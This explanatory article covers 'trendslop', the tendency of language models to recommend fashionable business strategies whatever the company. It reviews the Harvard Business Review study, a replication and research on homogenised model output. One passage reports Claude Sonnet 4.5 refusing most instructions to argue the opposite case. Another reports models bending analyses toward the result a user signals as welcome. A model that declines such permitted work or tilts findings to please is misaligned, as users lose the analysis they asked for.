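# "Trendslop": sameness in strategy advice from AI models, executives and investors

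## What strategy advice is and how it can become the same for everyone

Trendslop is the tendency of language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to recommend fashionable business ideas over what suits the particular case. The word comes from *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, in which three business-school researchers (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026) found that leading models mostly favoured the same strategies whatever the company. Human advisers also end up giving the same advice, sometimes because it is right.

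### Strategic decisions

A strategic decision commits a company to a course that is costly to reverse, and its results take a long time to appear and are hard to interpret. A supermarket chain makes a strategic decision when it borrows money to refit all its stores around fresh food, but not when it halves the price of yoghurt for a weekend.

*A Formal Theory of Strategy* defines strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide (or force) other choices". For example, if a grocer decides to be the cheapest in town, that choice largely determines how big its stores are, how many products it sells and how many staff it hires. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* adds that strategic decisions depend on the company's other decisions, both current and at other times, and on the decisions of other economic actors.

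Slow feedback makes strategy hard to learn. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, compares strategy with algorithmic trading, where firms quickly handed decisions to machines once a trusted measure showed that the machines did better. In strategy, feedback is slower, the causes of success are harder to identify, and people disagree about what counts as success. An ambitious plan may take years to produce results, and a company never sees the results of a plan it rejects. An adviser can therefore be wrong for a long time without finding out, which makes it tempting to treat agreement among advisers as a substitute for evidence.

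Agreement is better evidence for a sum than for strategy advice, because the value of a market position can depend on how many rivals hold it. If five clerks add up a column of figures separately and reach the same total, the total is probably right, and it stays right however many people know it. But suppose a town has four supermarkets and 40,000 households, of which 10,000 will pay extra for better food. Advice to go upmarket would be sound for any one supermarket if the other three ignored it, because it could win those 10,000 households while the others shared the remaining 30,000. If all four followed the advice, each would win only 2,500 of the 10,000 households, and the other 30,000 would have nowhere cheap to shop until a discounter opened.

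Something like this happened to IBM's personal computers. According to *Stuck in the Middle*, a Virginia Tech textbook chapter, IBM charged high prices and promised excellent service in return. Dell and other rivals then offered equal service for less, so IBM's machines no longer stood out, and the company eventually left the business. Some imitation is harmless. A grocer gives up no advantage by buying working refrigerators, for example, because every grocer needs them.

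### Low cost or a distinctive product

Much strategy advice still uses terms that Michael Porter of Harvard Business School set out in 1980. His "generic strategies" start from two ways of beating rivals. *Cost leadership* means having the lowest costs in the market, so a company can sell comparable goods for less and still profit. *Differentiation* means offering something that buyers see as better or unique, and charging more for it. A company can pursue either strategy across a whole market or only in a narrow part of it. Porter called the narrow approach *focus*.

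Aldi and Whole Foods have different strategies. Aldi stocks around 2,000 items, against a supermarket average of 31,000, according to Eat This, Not That, and its chief executive has said that about 90% of its goods are own-brand. A short list lets the chain buy more of each item and pay less for it. The property firm JLL's *Who's Winning Grocery?* groups Whole Foods with chains that attract shoppers who can afford to put health and the experience of shopping first. Combining the two models would be difficult, because a long list of speciality foods would undo the savings from a short one.

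The strategy that suits a company depends on its market. Virginia Tech's *Formulate Business-Level Strategy* lists the conditions in which cost leadership works well: rivals compete hard on price, many sellers offer identical products, there are few ways to make a product distinctive, buyers use it in much the same way, and switching sellers costs them little. An adviser who recommends differentiation should be able to say which of these conditions don't hold. Market conditions also change. McGraw Hill's *Aldi Expands as Grocery Prices Continue to Rise* (2026) notes that Aldi's approach attracted mostly shoppers on tight budgets until higher food prices widened its appeal.

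Porter warned against getting "stuck in the middle", where a company's prices are too high to attract bargain hunters and its products are too ordinary to attract other customers. Virginia Tech gives the example of Circuit City, an American electronics retailer. Best Buy matched its prices and gave better service, while Walmart and Target charged less for service that was no better. This left Circuit City in the middle, a position its managers had not necessarily chosen, and it closed in 2009.

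The evidence that being "stuck in the middle" hurts companies is weaker than the phrase's fame suggests. Campbell‐Hunt (2000), in *What have we learned about generic competitive strategy?*, pooled the research and found that cost and differentiation help distinguish companies' strategies, but that Porter's claim about performance "has yet to be supported". Nandakumar, Ghobadian and O'Regan (2011), in *Generic strategies and performance*, did find that manufacturers with one clear strategy outperformed those stuck in the middle, and that firms combining the two strategies did worse financially than firms that chose one. But neither strategy correlated strongly with financial performance. The economist John Kay, in *The best strategy is to be good*, compared companies' perceived market positions with their return on capital. Companies that were cheap and basic, expensive and good, or middling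 on both "all produced similar returns", while those that combined low cost with high quality did best.

Porter's terms are therefore useful for describing strategy advice but poorly suited to judging whether it is right. A model or consultant is not necessarily wrong to recommend differentiation or a mixture of strategies. Either recommendation is a problem if the adviser would have given the same one to Aldi, a discount grocer that competes on low prices.

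### Language models, single answers and agents

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text. Given a description of a grocer and a question, it calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different wording and sometimes a different recommendation. Researchers can therefore ask a question hundreds of times and count how often each answer appears.

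Such an answer is based on the model's training and whatever the user supplied, which might be only two sentences about the grocer. A language-model agent instead takes a series of actions towards a goal and can use the result of each to choose the next. An agent advising the grocer might retrieve sales figures for each store, propose a price cut in two of them, read the results a month later and change its recommendation. The agent can use these extra steps to correct a poor first idea, but it may also build on that idea.

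*Can AI Do Strategy?* describes four roles that a company could give an AI system, modelled on a human career. An analyst gathers and summarises information; an associate proposes options; a unit manager makes recurring decisions within set limits; a chief executive makes major commitments. Most of the evidence on sameness concerns single answers, which belong to the associate's role, where a person still decides. Those findings should not be assumed to apply to agents. The essay also notes that strategy studies typically test people working with only one model, so they cannot show how abilities change from one model to the next or whether different models agree.

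### Four levels of sameness

*Homogenisation* means that advice or choices become more alike than the differences between cases justify. Two identical grocers in identical towns might well deserve the same advice, so giving it to both would not necessarily be homogenisation. Sameness can appear at four levels, and evidence about one level does not establish whether it exists at the others.

- One model repeats itself. If it gives the same answer to the same question a hundred times, that is consistency, and a user might be glad of it. If it gives the same answer about a hundred different companies, the details of the companies are probably doing little work.
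- Different models agree. A manager who consults ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may believe that they amount to three opinions. How far they do depends on whether the models tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases, which statisticians call correlated errors.
- Users of one model converge. Each may find that the model improves a plan, while the plans as a group grow more alike. Nobody can see this from inside a single conversation.
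- Firms act alike. They open the same kinds of store, enter the same markets or buy the same kinds of company.

Customers and competitors feel the effect only at the last level, and advice may not get that far. Managers may ignore it or run out of money, or the board may say no. The word "differentiate" also covers many different actions. Bain & Company, a consultancy, describes three popular American grocers that stand out in different ways: H-E-B with Texan products and local suppliers, Wegmans with its own brands and prepared foods, and Publix with customer service. A study that counted only the word would record perfect agreement among them, although shoppers could easily tell the stores apart.

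Firms can also grow alike without a shared adviser, because they watch one another or face the same customers. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises theoretical work by Neshenko and Ryall on how AI systems that compete directly might settle into self-reinforcing patterns in which innovation stops. This result comes from a model of a market, and it is not yet known whether real markets behave the same way.

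### Five advisers and one grocer

Suppose a regional grocer is losing shoppers to Walmart and Aldi. Its owners ask five advisers what to do, and all five tell them to differentiate.

Bain & Company gives most regional grocers much the same reasonable advice. In a brief that draws on a survey of more than 14,000 American grocery shoppers, it recommends that they pick one or two things to excel at and keep prices within 15% of the cheapest local competitor. It recommends competing on low prices only to a few chains with unusually low costs, such as WinCo, which often undercuts even Walmart, takes no credit cards and employs nobody to pack bags. JLL's figures show growth at both the expensive and cheap ends of the market. Visits rose by 9.8% at Whole Foods and 8.3% at Aldi, against 0.3% at established Kroger stores, although traditional supermarkets still receive 73.2% of all grocery visits.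 These figures measure visits rather than profits, and a grocer can't use them to decide which end to move towards, because that depends on its own costs, its shoppers and its rivals' plans.

The five advisers may have agreed because they each had good evidence for the same conclusion. One found from the accounts that the grocer pays suppliers far more than Aldi does. Another interviewed shoppers and learned that they come for the butcher. The rest studied local prices, store sites and rivals' plans. All five found reasons to avoid a price war. This agreement is genuine, and the owners have good reason to trust it. They would have less reason if all five had relied on a single shopper survey, because a flaw in it would mislead them all.

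The five may instead share a *default lean*, an option they favour before anyone tells them about the case. In that case, they would have recommended differentiation whatever the accounts showed, even to WinCo, so the owners have received closer to one independent opinion than five. The advisers could be five language models, or five people who took similar courses. According to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the content of the average strategy class has changed little in more than thirty years. A default lean is often right, since a popular idea may suit most companies, and this makes it harder to notice.

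Copying would look the same to them. The best-known adviser speaks first and says "differentiate". The second has figures showing that the grocer could match Aldi's costs, but assumes that the first must know better, so keeps quiet about the figures and agrees. The others hear two confident voices and join them. Economists call this *herding*, which means choosing something because others chose it, against or without one's own information. When people who decide in sequence each set aside their own evidence like this, the result is an information cascade. Following a better-informed colleague can be sensible for the individual, but it harms the group, which never hears about the figures.

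Finally, the five may have the same incentives. They may all doubt the plan but recommend it because an adviser who fails with the usual recommendation keeps more clients than one who fails with an unusual one. Or they may all sell store redesigns, or have noticed that the owners want a more elegant shop. They could then give the same advice without sharing a belief or knowing what the others said. Preference tuning, the training stage that adjusts a language model towards answers people rate highly, may work loosely like such an incentive if people would rather read about distinctive brands than about cheaper shelving.

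These causes can combine, and all of them produce the same one-page memo. The advice may still be right even if the reasons for it are bad. A grocer with high costs and a loved butcher should probably differentiate, even if its advisers never considered those facts. But the owners would learn much more from seeing whether the advice changes when an important fact does than from the memo alone. If the grocer turned out to have the lowest costs in the region, advisers who had weighed the evidence should reconsider, while those with a strong enough default preference for differentiation would still recommend it.

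Fashionable advice can do considerable harm to a company it doesn't suit. Kay (1996) recalls that the retailer British Home Stores followed the fashionable advice to pursue quality and decided to move upmarket. Marks & Spencer's customers were happy where they were, and British Home Stores' own customers did not want to pay more.

### What the evidence has to settle

For language models, the basic question is whether their recommendations change enough when the facts about a company change. If they don't, the next questions are why models from different developers would favor the same strategies and whether consulting several of them helps. For people, the questions are whether those who write business ideas with a model produce more similar ideas than those who write alone, and whether their ideas are better or worse. When models run a simulated company, forecast which ventures will raise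 money or trade in an experimental market, researchers can score their decisions and ask whether the models agree because they are right.

Judging how much sameness AI adds to strategy advice requires a comparison with people. Romasanta and colleagues likened a language model to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant". Fortune (2026) quoted the passage and suggested that AI might present an old problem in a new medium. If executives, consultants and venture investors already imitate one another heavily, a model with a strong default lean may add little sameness. But it could add a great deal if thousands of firms that used to copy different peers began to consult the same few systems.

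## The trendslop experiment

Romasanta and colleagues tested whether language models consider the company before recommending a strategy. They gave a model two opposing courses of action, asked it to pick one, and repeated this thousands of times with different models, companies and wording. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the researchers expected a model to pick different courses for different companies if it used the details of each case. But most answers clustered around the same courses.

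The results appeared in March 2026 in Harvard Business Review, a management magazine. The researchers do not seem to have published a full paper with their prompts and data, so some of their figures are hard to interpret.

### Seven choices and seven systems

The seven systems included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers counted ChatGPT and GPT-5 separately because they also queried GPT-5 through its API, which lets software use a model without the chat product. They tested each system on seven strategic tensions, or choices between two opposed courses. The grocery examples below are illustrations.

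| Strategic tension | What it could mean for a grocer | How the models leaned |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation or commoditisation | Sell better food for more, or ordinary food for less | Strongly to differentiation |
| Augmentation or automation | Give staff software that helps them order stock, or let the software order it | Strongly to augmentation |
| Long term or short term | Refit the stores, or raise cash this year | Strongly to the long term |
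| Collaboration or competition | Share a warehouse with a rival, or go after its shoppers | To collaboration |
| Decentralisation or centralisation | Let store managers choose the products, or choose them at head office | To decentralisation |
| Incremental or radical innovation | Improve the stores a little each year, or replace them with home delivery | To incremental innovation |
| Exploration or exploitation | Try a new line of business, or get more from the existing stores | Divided |

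Each average in the article's charts is based on 50 runs. A fair coin tossed 50 times usually lands heads between 18 and 32 times, so a model that picked differentiation in nearly every run was not choosing at random.

A model that picks one strategy in a high share of its answers may only slightly prefer it. Suppose a consultant thinks the case for differentiation is very slightly better than the case for low prices. If a client demands a choice and asks 50 times, the consultant will answer "differentiate" 50 times.

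The choice between exploration and exploitation was the exception because the models disagreed with one another. The University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study, *AI Strategy Consulting*, reports that ChatGPT tended to favour exploration while other models leaned more towards exploitation. Their average could look balanced even if one model recommended new ventures to every company and another recommended them to none, so the disagreement doesn't show that the advice was better suited to each company. A manager who consulted two such models would get opposite recommendations that had little to do with the business.

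### Rewording the question

Because many users would blame the prompt for a generic answer, Romasanta and colleagues ran more than 15,000 further trials on ChatGPT with different prompts. They reversed the order of the two options, asked for pros and cons before the answer, and offered pretend rewards for accuracy, according to Winsome Marketing's *Harvard Research Says AI Business Strategy Is "Trendslop"*.

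These changes shifted the answers by less than 2% on differentiation and augmentation, and by about 22% on the other five tensions. Winsome Marketing applies the 2% figure to every prompt variation, which makes ChatGPT seem more rigid than it was. If the shifts are percentage points, a model that had picked the long term in 90% of its answers might now pick it in 68%. That would be a large change, though the model would still clearly favor the long term.

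Changing the order of the options had a 19% effect by itself, and their order has no bearing on which strategy is best for a grocer. Most of the 22% therefore did not reflect better advice.

Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia had already measured this habit in older models. In experiments described in Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), they asked versions of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 which of two sets of items was more similar to a third. Across 5,447 prompts, the models chose the first option listed 63% of the time. Telling a model that the order didn't matter made no significant difference. When they combined the answers to many differently worded prompts, the share fell to almost exactly 50%.

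A company could use the same method, but it would remove only the effect of order. Suppose a model picks differentiation in 95% of answers when that option comes first and 85% when it comes second. Averaging the two gives 90%, which is a cleaner measure of the model's default lean but does not reduce it.

Some instructions may have more effect. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments from psychology and economics designed to reveal human biases. Prompting the models to make rational decisions reduced the biases. The large, advanced models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs, but in tasks about preferences, answers became more human-like as models became larger and more advanced. Strategy questions involve both beliefs and preferences. A grocer has to estimate how Aldi would respond to a price cut,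 and its owners have to decide how much risk to accept. An instruction to be rational might improve the estimate without changing the model's attitude to risk.

### Describing the company

In more than 15,000 further trials, the researchers varied the description of the company, and the answers shifted by an average of 11%. This is the most important result for the claim that models give everyone the same advice, because good advice should depend on the company, even if it need not depend on how the question is worded.

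The 11% is smaller than the 19% effect of option order. Even if the 19% applied only to the five more flexible tensions and order had no effect on the other two, the average across all seven would be about 14%. ChatGPT's answers therefore seem to have depended at least as much on the order of the options as on the company.

Whether 11% is too little is harder to judge, because an average doesn't show which companies' advice changed. If nine of ten grocers had high costs and one had the lowest costs in the region, an excellent adviser might tell the nine to differentiate and the one to compete on price. Only 10% of those answers would differ from the advice of someone who told all ten to differentiate. An average shift of 11% could therefore come from a model that changed its advice exactly where it should, or from one that changed it slightly for every company. Results for each company would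 show which had happened.

The company descriptions also matter. The researchers compared start-ups with conglomerates, and in one case told the model it was advising a traditional construction company instead of a technology start-up. Some construction companies compete on price and others on quality, so knowing the industry gives an adviser little reason to recommend a different strategy. A harder test would be to tell the model that the company has the lowest costs in its market and that its customers care only about price.

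A small replication, *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, found that company details could reverse the advice. It tested four of the tensions with three kinds of prompt, in 240 runs with GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model) and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a generic prompt, GPT-4o mostly picked the fashionable option. When given details of a specific company, it reversed its recommendation completely, and the share of its answers classed as direct rose from 72% to 98%. Claude responded to company details about as strongly.

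If the pilot's 240 runs were split evenly, each combination of model, tension and prompt had only ten, so the pilot cannot overturn a study with tens of thousands of trials. It is still evidence against a general rule that context barely matters. The two results would also be compatible if most descriptions in the original study gave little reason to switch and those in the pilot gave a strong one.

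Work outside strategy has also found large effects of context. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 models on economic choices and found that cues about the situation substantially changed what all of them chose. The effect remained large in the most advanced models, and step-by-step reasoning sometimes increased it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment setting shifts its preferences mainly on subjective questions, while its answers to questions with an objective anchor stay stable. It also found that a neutral prompt brings out a distinct set of preferences rather than an average of those in other settings. A model's answer about a nameless company may therefore be a poor guide to its answers about real ones.

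Sensitivity to context is useful only if the model responds to the right things. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) created artificial data on hospital mergers, so they knew the correct conclusion. They asked 14 models to analyse the data, sometimes adding a cue about which result would be welcome. The models most likely to be right without the cue were often the ones it influenced most. In the grocer's case, the advice should not change because the chairman has always wanted a cheese counter.

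### The hybrid trap

When the researchers let the models answer freely, the models often recommended both options at once, such as differentiation and cost leadership. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap". According to Rogelberg, ChatGPT sometimes did this even when asked to pick one.

The grocer's owners might receive a plan to improve the fresh food, cut prices, invest for the next decade and protect this year's profit. Each item is sensible, but the plan doesn't cover the decision the owners wanted help with, which is what to give up when the money runs out.

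Romasanta and colleagues relied on the traditional warning that a company pursuing both low costs and a distinctive product risks getting stuck in the middle. The evidence for that warning is mixed, so a recommendation to combine the two isn't necessarily a mistake, but it is one when the model can't explain how the particular company would pay for both.

Free answers also complicate the main result, because managers rarely ask a model just to choose between two words. If models usually answer open questions with "do both", the forced choices exaggerate how often they tell users simply to differentiate. Users might still all get the same advice, but it would be a balanced plan instead of differentiation.

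### Half is not a neutral share

The article treats 50% as neutral, so a model that picks differentiation much more than half the time counts as biased. Half is the right baseline for option order, because if researchers put each option first equally often, an adviser who ignores the order will choose the first one half the time. But nothing similar guarantees that half of all companies should differentiate.

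There are good reasons to expect more than half. Only one company in a market can have the lowest costs, while several can be distinctive in different ways. Bain followed this logic when it advised only a few regional grocery chains to compete on low prices. Most companies are not about to run out of cash, so an adviser who knows nothing else might reasonably favour the long term.

Suppose that 80 of 100 grocers should differentiate and 20 should compete on price. An adviser who tossed a coin for each would advise about 50 correctly and look neutral on the chart. An adviser who told all 100 to differentiate would advise 80 correctly and look extremely biased. A perfect adviser would tell 80 to differentiate and would also look biased. Nobody can tell good advisers from bad ones by their share of "differentiate" answers without some idea of which grocers should compete on price.

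Expecting an equal split is easier to defend when researchers design the options to be equally acceptable. *CCD-Bench* (2025) offered 17 models several answers to the same dilemma, each valid in a different group of cultures. All 17 chose the Nordic answer most often, on average 20.2% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. They chose the Eastern European answer 5.6% of the time. Because every option was valid, such a strong shared preference needs an explanation. An uneven split in the trendslop experiment would mean the same thing only if the options were equally good for each company.

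This gap weakens the case that a lopsided chart shows biased advice. It does not affect the findings that most models lean the same way and that company descriptions have a small effect.

### The word "commoditisation"

Commoditisation usually means that a product has become interchangeable with its rivals, so buyers care only about price. Companies try to avoid this, whereas cost leadership is a strategy they can choose and make money from. Aldi's managers might happily say that they pursue cost leadership, but few managers would say that they plan to commoditise their own shops.

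A model that rejects "commoditisation" may therefore not be rejecting low costs. Researchers could check by describing the same grocer three times, calling the alternative to differentiation "commoditisation", then "cost leadership", then "having the lowest costs and charging less". If the models still chose differentiation nearly every time, the original result would be much stronger. If they chose it far less often when the alternative had one of the other two names, much of their apparent preference for differentiation would be an effect of the word "commoditisation".

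The type of question can change which answer models agree on. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) asked models about brands in 42 categories. When asked to name a brand, models mostly gave market leaders such as Nike and Chrome. Asking them to recommend one changed the most common answer in 16 categories, and a two-step request to pick one changed it in 26, with Brooks replacing Nike and Firefox replacing Chrome. The models tended to switch to the same new brand, so there was still a consensus.

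Rephrasing a request for a recommendation seems to change the answer little, though asking for something other than a recommendation can change it a lot. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek had stable favourites across different groups of users and different versions of a question. In at least half the topics, all three included their own favourite among their first five recommendations more than 80% of the time. Replacing "commoditisation" with "cost leadership" is arguably a larger change than rephrasing, because the two terms describe different things.

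The unattractive label weakens the claim that models neglect cost leadership. It hardly weakens the results on long-term and short-term strategies, where both labels are ordinary descriptions. If a more appealing label did change the answers, this would support the researchers' view that models respond to how business terms sound.

### No people and no results

The researchers did not give the same choices to managers, consultants or students. If 95% of consultants also chose differentiation for every company, the models would be no more uniform than the people they might replace, but if consultants chose differently for different companies, replacing them with models would make the advice worse. The researchers' comparison of a model to a junior consultant is therefore a plausible guess.

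The missing comparison does not affect the findings about the models. A manager who wants advice about a particular company has a problem if the model's advice doesn't reflect the company's details, even if a junior consultant would have ignored them too.

The study also did not test whether the advice was good. It measured only how often models gave it, although the "slop" in "trendslop" implies that the advice is poor. No company followed the advice, and no panel of experts judged which answer suited which case. Real outcomes would take years to collect and would depend on much besides the strategy. It would be quicker to use Allen and Peterson's method. Researchers could invent companies whose accounts and customers clearly favour one strategy, then count how often a model recommends it. This would not settle the hard cases, on which good strategists disagree, but there would be no reason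 to trust a model with those if it failed the easy ones.

### Five models on corporate responsibility

Ontrup, Bush and colleagues (2025) found in *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* that models agree on some business questions and split on others. In August 2025 they gave five models two questionnaires, originally written for people, about ethics in business and environmental work with suppliers and customers. Each model completed each questionnaire 100 times, with instructions not to explain its answers. The table shows the average ratings. The first three statements are rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), and the supplier ratings go up to 7.

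| Model | Responsibility and profit are compatible | Ethics is the most important thing for a firm | Nothing else matters if stockholders are unhappy | Environmental work with suppliers is important (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.02 | 7.33 | 2.69 | 6.73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.86 | 6.82 | 1.81 | 6.98 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.00 | 8.69 | 6.96 | 5.68 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 8.83 | 9.00 | 7.43 | 5.85 |
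| Mistral 7B | 7.12 | 7.03 | 2.86 | 6.01 |

All five models gave high ratings to ethics, environmental work, and the compatibility of responsibility and profit. GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral clearly disagreed with putting stockholders first, while DeepSeek and LLaMA tended to agree with it. A company that asked Claude whether to close a profitable but polluting plant might get a different answer from one that asked LLaMA.

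Ontrup and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and LLaMA may favor a more traditional, shareholder-focused view, but the models' other answers make this doubtful. Both also gave the highest ratings to the statement that ethics is the most important thing a firm can do, and a firm can't put both ethics and its stockholders above everything else. Perhaps the two models were more inclined to agree with any statement, but that can't fully explain their answers because they gave the lowest ratings on suppliers.

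The questionnaire worked badly because the models' answers to related ethics statements often did not correlate. Ontrup and colleagues therefore analysed only one statement from each group, so the split over stockholders is based on answers to a single statement.

The researchers then told the models to answer as an employee of a company with a particular culture, and the ratings changed a lot. Models rated responsibility and profit as most compatible in a family-like "clan" culture and least compatible in a competitive "market" culture. LLaMA rated them as compatible only in the clan culture. Oddly, the market culture raised agreement that ethics comes first.

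This result is compatible with the small effect of company descriptions in the trendslop experiment, because the two kinds of context give a model different information. A culture prompt tells the model which values to express, so it can adjust its ratings to match. With a description of a construction company, the model has to work out what the facts imply for strategy. Models may be good at adopting a company's values and worse at reasoning from its circumstances, although neither study tested this directly.

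### The researchers' advice to managers

Romasanta and colleagues recommend using models to find more options, risks and points of view, and leaving the decision to people. The University of Duisburg-Essen lists further precautions from the article. Managers should ask for strong arguments for the unfashionable option, treat a hybrid recommendation as a warning, and examine the risks and benefits of each option separately. They should not expect a detailed description of the company to remove the models' lean toward fashionable options.

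Asking a model for the opposite case takes little effort and may uncover an option the owners overlooked, but some models often don't comply. In the 240-run replication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow 75% of direct instructions to argue against its usual position, compared with 27.5% for GPT-4o. Claude kept recommending collaboration even when told to argue for aggressive competition.

If a model does comply and writes a persuasive case for low prices at Whole Foods, then its persuasive case for low prices at the regional grocer proves little. Changing the grocer's costs and asking again in a fresh conversation would be a better test.

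### The explanation from training text

Romasanta and colleagues attribute this bias to the text that models learn from. Online business writers present "differentiation", "augmentation" and "collaboration" as modern and desirable, and "commoditisation" and "hierarchy" as old or unpleasant. A model that predicts likely words would then tend to recommend whatever those writers praise. The researchers also think that models learn from much less classic strategy theory, including Porter's case for cost leadership, than recent management writing.

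This explanation fits the two most persistent results, the preferences for differentiation and augmentation, which rewording hardly affected. Both words have a much better reputation than their alternatives. It also suggests why a model might recommend differentiation to a discount grocer, since few articles praise a chain for spending less on shelving.

Other results fit less well. Several models leaned towards "exploitation", even though the word has an ugly everyday meaning. The models also preferred incremental to radical innovation, although business writers have praised disruption for decades. Similar training text also can't fully explain why ChatGPT differed from the other models on exploration.

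The experiment could not show what caused the lean, because the researchers compared finished models without changing what any of them had learned. Preference tuning could produce the same lean. To separate the two possible causes, researchers would have to give one model the same seven choices before and after tuning.

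## Why separately built models give similar answers

Romasanta and colleagues attributed trendslop to the business writing that models learn from, but their experiment could not test this. Other researchers have looked for similar agreement among models on questions outside business, and some have examined models partway through training. Their results suggest that models pick up similar leanings from similar text, and that later training strengthens them.

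### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,070 questions from real chatbot conversations, all with many possible good answers. Some were requests for a motto or a product description, and about 15% were for help with brainstorming, the category closest to strategy advice. The researchers put 100 of the questions to more than 70 models and described the results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times, with settings that allowed a lot of randomness.

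The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists, and the similarity between two lists is scored from close to 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.

When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. The average was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer, and GPT-4o, from an American one. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both models used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

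### A stricter comparison

These scores exaggerate the agreement. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, 0.1 to 0.2, as a baseline. Two answers to the same question would score higher than that even if they contained different ideas, because they share a topic and usually a style.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used answers from 43 of the original models to measure how much this matters. Pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity, about the same as the least similar pairs of models in the original study. Two advisers' answers could therefore score 0.7 even if one recommended a cheese counter and the other a price war. But pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different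 ideas, so some of the effect remained.

Counting ideas directly shows the agreement more clearly. One of the original questions asked for a metaphor involving time, and Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the answers. That is strong agreement, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

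### Newer models

Newer models still give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, most of them more recent, and found that answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for single-word answers, which avoided the need for similarity scores. Most models answered each of 96 prompts eight times. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to pick any word. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data.

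Parikh's results also suggest that finding an unconventional model may not add much variety. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, they chose mustard 91% of the time. Across successive releases, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen moved closer to the common answers, while Claude's fifth generation moved away from them.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 25 features of their writing. Between 2024 and 2026, each model became more consistent in its own writing on 17 of the 22 features that changed significantly, while different models became less alike on 14 of 21. However, many of these features concern wording and layout, and current models were most alike in overall meaning. Two models can still give a grocer the same advice to differentiate, one in bullet points and the other in paragraphs.

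### Shared text and instruction tuning

Developers first train a model to predict text, much of it from the web. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of models' legal judgments, notes that many leading models may be trained on overlapping collections of text, especially those derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Models that learn from much the same text are likely to acquire some of the same tendencies. Developers also use similar designs and training methods.

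Shared text does not explain why a model gives the same answer almost every time. If 70% of the relevant writing favoured differentiation, a model that reproduced those proportions would still recommend something else 30% of the time, so some other factor must make models' answers more uniform than the text they learned from.

Part of the similarity arises during instruction tuning, when developers train the model on example requests and good responses. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found that answers were already very similar after this stage, before any preference tuning. They then tested whether the examples create the model's favourite answers or bring out ones it already had.

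Researchers took a version of Llama 3.1 that had only been trained to predict text, and tuned it on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five topics they planned to test. On four of the five, the tuned model still gave one comparison more often than others, so it had probably acquired these tendencies before the tuning. The researchers then added one example for each topic. When the example used the model's most common comparison, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. Five to seven copies of an implausible example were needed to change the answer.

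If strategy advice works the same way, a few articles praising low-cost grocers would do little to change a model that already leans towards differentiation. But the experiment used a small model writing metaphors, and nobody has repeated it with business choices.

### Models trained on other models' answers

Developers often train new models on examples written by existing ones, so an answer that one company's model gives often can pass directly to another's. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the effects of such examples in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the training data and intermediate versions.

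One version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. This stage removed 62% of the variety in the original model's answers, and preference tuning removed another 4%. A second version also learned from answers by several of OpenAI's models, among other sources. It lost 38% of its variety at the first stage and 23% during preference tuning. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the original variety. The comparison is imperfect because the developers built the second version on top of the first after its initial tuning.

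Some of the lost variety was undesirable. On a programming test, 38% of the narrowing remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, so most of it came from making fewer mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained. In creative writing, both tuned versions produced much less varied stories than the original model, but a model used as a judge chose their stories more than 97% of the time.

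These measurements show how much each model narrowed, but not whether it moved towards other companies' models. Parikh provides some evidence on this from three training processes with published intermediate versions, in which instruction tuning produced the largest move towards other models' answers.

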